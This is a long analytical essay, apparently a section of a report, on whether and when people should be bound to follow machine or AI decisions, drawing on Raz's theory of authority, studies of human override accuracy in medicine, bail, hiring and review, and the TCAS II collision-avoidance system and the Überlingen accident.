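A cost calculation may convince an airline, but it doesn't explain why a pilot who feels sure the command is wrong should obey it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks the more general question of how anyone can justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

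*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions in Raz's theory of authority. The person must conform better to the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by following their own judgement. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself, which would rule out, say, the choice of a career. And the authority's commands must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the person. When all three hold, the command pre-empts the person's own reasons against acting. Raz doesn't think this means giving up one's judgement, because the person has used it to recognise that somebody else's is better on this subject.

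A collision-avoidance system fits this account fairly well. The pilot already has every reason to avoid the other aircraft, the equipment calculates from the positions of both, and nobody's autonomy depends on choosing whether to climb. The account's third condition is harder to apply to machines, since the equipment doesn't try to weigh anything on the pilot's behalf. But its engineers did that weighing, and because the logic is fixed, they can point to the rules that contain it. A learned alert model is a harder case. If it was trained on the alerts that earlier analysts escalated, its output may reflect what they found suspicious, which is not quite the same as what launderers do, and an analyst who follows it could be repeating their habits.

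Writers on AI have mostly applied the idea to belief. Lange rejects complete deference to AI and thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system must stay accurate within its domain, its reliability must be checked continually, and users must have a way to notice when they should stop deferring. Narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), legitimate authority requires a sufficient understanding of what a particular technology does. People can reasonably let a calculator replace their own arithmetic, but a tool that summarises documents has authority only to produce a draft, which someone must check against the originals.

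Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that some parts of Raz's work seem to require the subject to believe in the authority and others don't. A bank that binds its analysts to a model should show them the test results, because otherwise they are just following an instruction from management delivered by computer.

*Against Deference to Authority* objects that Raz's own reasoning supports something weaker than deference. If the aim is good outcomes, people will likely do better by obeying out of automatic habit, which they can break in exceptional cases, than by excluding their own reasons altogether. The rule for resolution advisories already has this form, since it makes an exception for danger to the aircraft. A good exception covers situations so plain that people rarely invoke it by mistake, not every case where they disagree. This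 keeps *f* in the inequality close to zero.

The service conception also can't justify handing over every part of a decision. A model may be better than anyone at estimating how likely a payment is to be criminal, but the costs *M* and *R* depend on how much inconvenience to innocent customers is acceptable to catch one launderer. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI assistance doesn't settle what it is rational to choose if the values of the options don't. People with the authority to take responsibility for those costs should set them before the machine starts deciding.

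### Conditions for binding a person

Making a machine's output binding is easiest to defend when all of the following hold:

1. The machine has outperformed proficient people on the cases it actually meets. This requires measuring the people too. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, complains that organisations demand full transcripts from AI voice agents in call centres while judging the human operators who handle the same calls mainly through periodic samples.
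2. The person has too little time to deliberate. With more time, people can gather information that the machine lacks, and *d* should rise.
3. The task is narrow, so that a test can cover most of what will happen. "Climb or descend" is narrow, and "decide whether this customer is honest" is not.
4. The worst error is tolerable or reversible. An average cost conceals a rare disaster, especially one that has never happened during testing.
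5. Somebody can tell when the machine has left the range in which it was tested. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".
6. People who suffer from a wrong decision can appeal to someone who has the power to change it. In some places the law gives them this right, but the argument for it doesn't depend on the law.

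An arrangement that fails one condition can sometimes still be binding, but its design should change. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. Nobody can respond in time, so a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. She concluded that the plant shouldn't be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A shortage of time is therefore a reason to distrust human intervention, but it doesn't show that the machine is good enough.

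Sometimes a designer can meet a condition by limiting what the machine may decide. Zerilli and co-authors describe a machine-learning system that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned to introduce in 2018. The corporation handled about two million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. The system could accept straightforward claims but not decline any, so the worst it could do on its own was pay someone who didn't qualify. Because it passed doubtful claims to staff, it didn't need to be superhuman at judging them.

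Bank analysts' work usually doesn't meet the second condition, since most alerts can wait while somebody makes a phone call. The case for binding analysts therefore has to rest on the consequences of error and on good measurements. The case is stronger for binding them to the software's choice of which transactions to pass over, because no bank could employ enough people to read every transaction.

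### Situations nobody planned for

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer assessing the warning, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. He was right, as the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. A rule requiring him to accept the system's output might have started a nuclear war.

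The arrangement would have failed almost every condition above. Nobody could have measured the system's accuracy on real attacks. There was also time to think, about 30 minutes according to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021). The worst error was irreversible, and when *M* is that large, an override is worth having even if the person rarely corrects the machine and often spoils a correct output.

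But Petrov's case is weak evidence that people generally handle surprises better than machines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* warns against generalising from a sample of one and points out that nobody knows how often nuclear warning systems correctly raised no alarm.

People have also made unexpected situations worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The plant's fixed-logic safety system started auxiliary pumps. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the operators relied on misleading readings, concluded that there was too much water, and shut the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A local journalist later said "the plant would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps alone.

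Neither story shows which kind of mistake is more common. Novelty remains a serious difficulty because the fifth condition is hard to meet. A machine may detect a failed sensor but miss a new criminal method that appears nowhere in its data. It is safer to assume that a learned model will miss some departures, and to keep checking a sample of its decisions by other means.

Even when a machine detects trouble, a person has to be able to take over. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The Airbus's flight computer, which used fixed logic, normally overrode any pilot input that would stall the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, it withdrew that protection, sounded an alarm and handed control to the crew. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. All 228 people on board died. Both junior pilots had spent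 most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly by hand.

Loss of skill is an objection to binding people even when the machine deserves its authority. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. The most successful automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software development, recommends regular unaided practice and measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches. A bank could do something similar by giving analysts old cases each month without the model's recommendation.

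Leaving people formally free doesn't solve this problem, since someone who accepts a machine's advice every day loses practice just as surely. The comparison should therefore include the effort of keeping people competent in both cases. If the model fails, a bank that hasn't kept its staff in practice can hold payments and stop work until the model is fixed, which an airline can't do.

### Blame without control

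After Three Mile Island, early newspaper reports mainly blamed the operators. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

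Binding people to a machine's decision may protect them from some unfair blame, even though it reduces their control still further. A reviewer with a nominal right to override is easy to blame for not using it. If a written rule required the reviewer to comply, it is easier to hold whoever wrote the rule responsible. The reviewer should still answer for carrying out the output properly and using the exceptions sensibly, but the owner of the control level should answer for the output itself.

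Organisations and the public don't necessarily follow that logic. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software controls most of a typical flight. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, which suggests that some are tempted to. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising AI agents, argues that builders and deployers should share the responsibility, and that deployers should give users the time, authority and resources to act on what they find.

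Operators aren't always blamed when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians' screens indicated that no dose had been delivered, and the press attributed the harm to a computer fault. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. An organisation that binds its staff to a machine's decisions should therefore decide who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, and keep the evidence an investigator would need to confirm it.

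### The people the decision is about

Raz's argument applies to the person who follows the command, not to the customer whose account a bank freezes. That customer never accepted the model as an authority and may have good reasons to distrust it.

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato about two doctors. One just treats the patient, while the other also talks to the patient and uses persuasion throughout the treatment. Plato's speakers prefer the second, even though both doctors aim to cure the same disease. On this view, a correct decision can still wrong somebody if no one listened to them or gave them reasons. Lazar, a philosopher, holds that, with rare exceptions, people can exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act. The inequality has no term for this complaint,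 and a larger *M* wouldn't capture it, because the complaint applies to correct decisions too.

This objection has little force against a command to climb, which involves no judgement about a person, but it is much stronger against a machine that decides who gets a loan, a diagnosis or access to their own money. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), about diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that no autonomous system should produce a final, unreviewable clinical outcome, however well it performs, and that a patient or clinician must be able to have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it.

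An appeal can meet much of this demand without giving every operator a right to override. The front-line employee follows the output, and a different person, who isn't bound by it, hears the customer and can reverse the result. Review is also more likely to reduce errors when it is limited to appeals. People are more likely to challenge wrong decisions than right ones, so the machine's error rate among appealed cases should be higher than its average. If that rate is 20%, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs reduces it to 14%. When the same reviewer checked every case, the error rate rose from 2% to 5.9%.

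An appeal doesn't help people who never find out about the decision, and it may come too late for someone who has missed a rent payment. In those cases the organisation has to look for errors itself or give the machine less authority.

### Averages that hide bad results

A machine can be more accurate than people on average but less accurate for some of those it judges. Suppose people working alone are wrong 8% of the time for every kind of customer, while the machine is wrong 1% of the time for nine customers in ten and 11% of the time for the rest. Making the machine's decisions binding would cut the average error rate from 8% to 2%, but it would raise the rate for one customer in ten from 8% to 11%.

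Letting people override a machine's decisions may not correct its bias, because they can absorb that bias themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the number.

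The first condition, measured superiority, therefore has to hold for each important group of cases as well as overall. A bank can make its alert model binding for the kinds of account on which it does well, and advisory for the rest. But when the groups differ by race or sex, this split would leave some customers with a worse model and only a promise of human oversight. The bank should then fix the model before making its decisions binding for any customer.

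## How well people check and override machine decisions

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Most of these experiments measured whether a person and a machine together did better than either did alone. They didn't directly measure the two rates in the override calculation: how often people correct a machine's errors and how often they spoil its correct outputs.

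### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = +0.64).

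The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

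One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Giving people the final say reduced accuracy most when the machine was better than they were, which is also when an organisation usually considers requiring people to follow the machine's decisions.

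Few of those experiments used generative AI, and the loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss appears again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

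AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are well behind current ones. Better models alone seem unlikely to remove the loss, though, because a stronger AI gives a person more correct answers to wrongly override. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies.

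Being able to talk with the AI may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 71% of the time. People talking to GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. The paper also applied the same method to 1,621 people from an older experiment who received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply. Those people did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

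Approving or rejecting a finished recommendation is closer to the older experiment. The contrast supports Chiodo and colleagues' preference for involved interaction over a single choice at the end, at least for accuracy.

Trials with doctors mostly fit the general pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who used AI for a first or second opinion diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

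### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Laboratory participants have little at stake and usually have no information that the machine lacks. But a manager who has interviewed an applicant might have good reasons to overrule a test score.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The vendor's algorithm, built from earlier workers' answers and later performance, rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain for firms where the median worker left after 99 days.

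Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and left a higher-rated one in the same pool unhired. The 445 managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had overruled the test because they knew something useful, those who did it more often should have made better hires.

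Some of this has innocent explanations. The data didn't record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took jobs elsewhere would seem to have overruled the test. But the pattern also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. Managers might also have chosen workers who would leave sooner but produce more, yet where firms recorded output per hour, exceptions did not noticeably raise it. The finding may not apply to skilled jobs, where an interview can reveal more.

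### Outcomes that nobody sees

A firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, because a decision reveals the outcome only of the option chosen. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this selection problem by studying applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Those rated green and yellow who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on.

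Bail decisions have a worse version of the problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 90 and detains the other ten. If all ten would have committed crimes, the judge's overrides were excellent. If none would have, the judge jailed ten people for nothing. The court's records look the same either way, because a detained defendant can't miss a hearing or commit a crime outside. (A bank that closes an alert rarely learns what the customer was doing, either.)

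Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes from 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The risk score was a simple points system, fitted statistically to past cases, and did not learn as it ran. Their method has three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Their cases show how often such defendants miss court or are rearrested when free, and the researchers extrapolated from them to a judge who releases everybody.
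2. They repeated this at many score cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise a judge who was merely stricter than the algorithm would look more skilled.

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overall, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% or so who beat the algorithm reported giving more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, and were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges tended to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for a serious violent crime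 while on release.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for the court to identify the best ones and let only them override. The method also assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires, so a judge who detains people for other reasons would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants separately, which makes it less likely that other motives explain the results.

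Recommendations also influence judges' decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change what a judge risks by making a decision. Presumably a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it.

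### Automation bias and distrust

Automation bias can make an expert abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the proportion was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts changed their answer to this question to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The numbers are too small to show that AI advice does net harm in this work, but trained people gave up correct answers in about 7% of assessments.

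The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is reluctance to use a machine's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested for this in an experiment where people could revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. It looked at cases where the AI contradicted a belief that a participant was at least 90% sure of and the participant barely changed it. On the next task, participants revised their belief in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times.

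Most of the apparent distrust after one seeming blunder probably came from people who seldom listened to the AI anyway. When the analysis allowed for differences between participants, the stage of the experiment and the advice they were responding to, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

People can distrust an AI even when they haven't seen it make a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. Because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, mostly keeping their own answers reduced their accuracy.

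### What makes people better or worse at checking

In the tumour experiment, experts abandoned correct answers about equally often with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People will therefore probably approve more outputs, whatever their quality, if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification.

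Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people use AI advice. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to a prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't fix this.

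An explanation can be most harmful when it is persuasive and the answer is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. Some physicians answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citations. Still, a reviewer who checks whether a report cites evidence may feel thorough while approving a mistake.

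People who decide before seeing the machine's answer are more likely to keep their own judgement, whether it is right or wrong. The people in Berger and colleagues' data had generally decided first, and they then ignored most of the correct advice. The first judgement is more useful if it stays independent. When the researchers simulated a procedure in which a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement, accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice. The gain came from accepting more correct AI answers. The second person was worse at rejecting wrong ones, doing so only 47% of the time, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

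Rare errors are harder to study because an experiment needs enough errors to count, but the face recognition results described earlier suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People can also check poorly when errors are frequent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where it was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. An organisation that sends only doubtful cases to its staff may therefore want to withhold the machine's answer until staff have given their own.

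### Green's objection to requiring human oversight

If people are often poor at checking algorithms, a law that requires them to check may make matters worse. Green (2022) argues that such laws give governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human reviewer seems to make it safe. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green also says that overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

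He would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve the case democratically before the agency could go ahead.

Human oversight varies in quality, but it is not useless. A tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, and people corrected most of the AI's mistakes about birds. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which covered cases that courts decide because one side never responded, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some. Because results vary this much, a regulator can require an organisation to prove that its own reviewers are effective.

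*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a possible test of human oversight. Overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode decisions correctly. A checklist would be cheaper, but an organisation could meet every item on it, such as having a stop button, even if nobody there could catch an error.

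This reply concedes much to Green, who also asks for evidence. The remaining dispute is over what an organisation may do before that evidence exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that testing is expensive, that results may not transfer between settings, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. This supports Green's view that the agency should bear the burden of proof. But his argument doesn't show that removing the reviewer would help, because an algorithm too flawed to use with a reviewer is still too flawed to use without one.

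### How often people correct errors and spoil correct outputs

Many studies report how often AI changes people's answers for better or worse, which is not the same as how well people check AI. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the model's help led physicians to correct 110 of their own wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those. The model was right in the other 644, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of those. Always accepting the model's answer would have given an accuracy of 87.5%. Physicians' overrides would be worth having only if a model error did more than twice as much harm as a wrong override.

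Similar arithmetic gives approximate figures for Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, assuming that people who agreed with the AI didn't then change their minds. For the bird and hotel-review tasks, the published accuracies give only limits on these figures. Here an error counts as corrected if the person's final answer was right, even if the person never considered accepting the machine's answer.

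| Task | Machine's error rate | Machine errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Ten datasets, average (Berger and colleagues) | 23% | About 45% | About 18% |
| Bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) | 27% | At least 63% | At most 14% |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) | 27% | Unknown | At least 5% |

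The bail and hiring studies can't fill in these columns because they can't separate the machine errors that people corrected from the correct outputs they wrongly overrode. They estimate the net effect of overrides, which is what a court or firm most needs to know.

When the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, people improved on it by 17 percentage points for birds but fell four points short of it for hotel reviews. Figures from one task are therefore a poor guide to another, and an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers on its own cases. The machines in the table were also wrong at least one time in eight, and few organisations would require staff to follow a machine that unreliable. With a more accurate machine, reviewers would probably correct a smaller share of the errors than these figures suggest.

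## Safety systems whose commands outrank the operator

Aviation has required pilots to follow a machine's commands for decades, and radar records show how often they do. TCAS II, the fixed-logic system that issues most of these commands, is installed on at least 25,000 aircraft, according to EUROCONTROL. Other safety systems pull up a fighter jet, brake a car or stop a train without waiting for the operator. What the operator can still override varies by system, partly because a train can stop safely and an aircraft in flight can't.

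### How TCAS II chooses a command

TCAS II measures danger in seconds. In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing. Suppose two airliners are flying head-on at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. If they are 10 nautical miles apart, the time to their closest approach is:

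10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 seconds

Two aircraft closing at 300 knots would take two minutes to cover the same distance. An alarm at a fixed distance would therefore come too late for the fast pair or much too early for the slow one.

Above about 20,000 feet, TCAS II can issue a resolution advisory (RA) once 35 seconds remain, when the head-on airliners are still nearly nine nautical miles apart. Near the ground, the threshold falls to 15 seconds. When the crew hear the earlier announcement, "Traffic, traffic", they look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible RA, but they must not manoeuvre in response to the announcement.

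Simple division works badly when two aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, 35 seconds is only 0.35 nautical miles, and a turn by either pilot could use up that distance very quickly. TCAS II therefore reduces the measured distance *r* before dividing:

time = (*r* − *D*²/*r*) ÷ closing speed

Here *D* is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude. With this correction, the slow pair sets off the alarm at about 1.3 nautical miles, while the head-on pair's alarm distance barely changes.

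The two aircraft must also be close in altitude, or on course to be, before TCAS II issues a command. The system works out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute, and normally chooses whichever leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if it can get enough distance another way. Then it picks the mildest manoeuvre that will work, which is often to level off. It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.

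The calculation assumes that the pilot will react in five seconds and then change the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. If the pilot spends ten seconds deciding whether the command makes sense, the aircraft will not fly the manoeuvre that the computer chose.

### Why the command outranks the controller

When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers have to choose opposite directions. Usually one detects the threat slightly earlier, picks a direction and transmits a restriction such as "do not pass above". The other then chooses a manoeuvre that fits. Occasionally both pick the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number then reverses its command. EUROCONTROL remarks that "coordination" is a slightly misleading word for this, because each computer transmits its choice without negotiating.

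This gives airlines a reason to bind pilots that doesn't depend on how good their judgement is. If a crew descend when commanded to climb, they could hit the other aircraft, whose system has already commanded a descent. Even two excellent pilots could steer into each other if each trusted their own judgement. EUROCONTROL warns that a crew who ignore an RA can make the other aircraft's system less effective than if their own aircraft had no TCAS II. The override calculation given earlier treats each decision separately, so it leaves out this effect on the other aircraft.

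The air traffic controller is poorly placed to do better. Controllers generally learn of an RA from the pilot's radio call. Some countries display RAs on the controller's screen, but up to several seconds late, and the command may have changed by then. The pilot can't rely on looking out of the window either, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the other crew may be about to respond to a command of their own.

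Authority therefore passes from the controller to the machine for a short, defined period. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and answers only "Roger". If the RA takes the aircraft off its cleared path, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft. The period normally ends when the computer announces "Clear of conflict" and the pilot returns to the previous clearance.

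Pilots must respond to stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings before an RA, and TCAS II issues no RAs below about 1,000 feet. A pilot who can't comply with an RA may do less than it requires, but must never manoeuvre the opposite way. This exception is more useful than a general right to disagree, because a pilot who does nothing at least doesn't disrupt the other crew's manoeuvre.

Such strict rules mean that pilots also follow some unnecessary commands. In Europe, more than two-thirds of RAs occur when the aircraft have not breached the controllers' minimum separation. In rare cases, a fault makes TCAS II treat its own aircraft as an intruder, and the crew must avoid a threat that doesn't exist. EUROCONTROL says nobody can reliably tell an unnecessary RA from a necessary one until they review the recordings afterwards.

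### Überlingen and the rule change

The rule was much less clear on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev 154 carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS II commanded a climb. The controller didn't know this and repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew were also descending, as their own TCAS had commanded. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

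TCAS II might still have reversed one of the commands, but version 7.0 handled chases like this one badly when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude. German investigators also found that the international rules, the airlines' manuals and the manufacturer's instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had not simply broken a clear rule.

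The same conflict of authority had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier between two airliners carrying 677 people. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend when their RA was to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed an RA to descend. Both crews swerved at the last moment, and 100 people on the 747 were injured.

ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to make clear that pilots must follow an RA even when it contradicts the controller. Europe did not require the corrected software, version 7.1, on all the airliners concerned until December 2015. EUROCONTROL records eight more cases of the version 7.0 flaw in European airspace in the five years after the collision. Even version 7.1 is limited by how quickly pilots can respond. When one crew isn't responding correctly, the system waits at least ten seconds after the first command before reversing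 it, because pilots need time to comply. It also won't reverse a command in the last four seconds before closest approach, when a pilot would have little chance of responding correctly.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots did not reliably follow RAs, even though the rule was clear. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They could assess 1,032 of 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. In their latest edition, they judge the responses by two methods.

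Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the RA. Method B accounts for what was physically possible by allowing the pilot five seconds to react and then assuming an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. It also adds a tolerance of 300 feet per minute because radar data is imprecise.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when the RA is to level off. A quarter of *g* changes its vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute each second. After five seconds of reaction and three of manoeuvring, an ideal pilot would still be descending at about 550 feet per minute. Method A marks this as a failure, while Method B accepts any descent slower than about 850. The difference changes the results a great deal:

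| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No clear response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The most alarming number, that a third of pilots fly the opposite way, is therefore probably wrong. It appeared in the first edition and has been widely repeated, including in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots. Michalski and Drozdowski later found that most of the "opposite" responses they looked into were late responses by pilots whose aircraft had been climbing or descending fast. They think Method A may over-count opposite responses, but would want recordings from the aircraft to confirm this.

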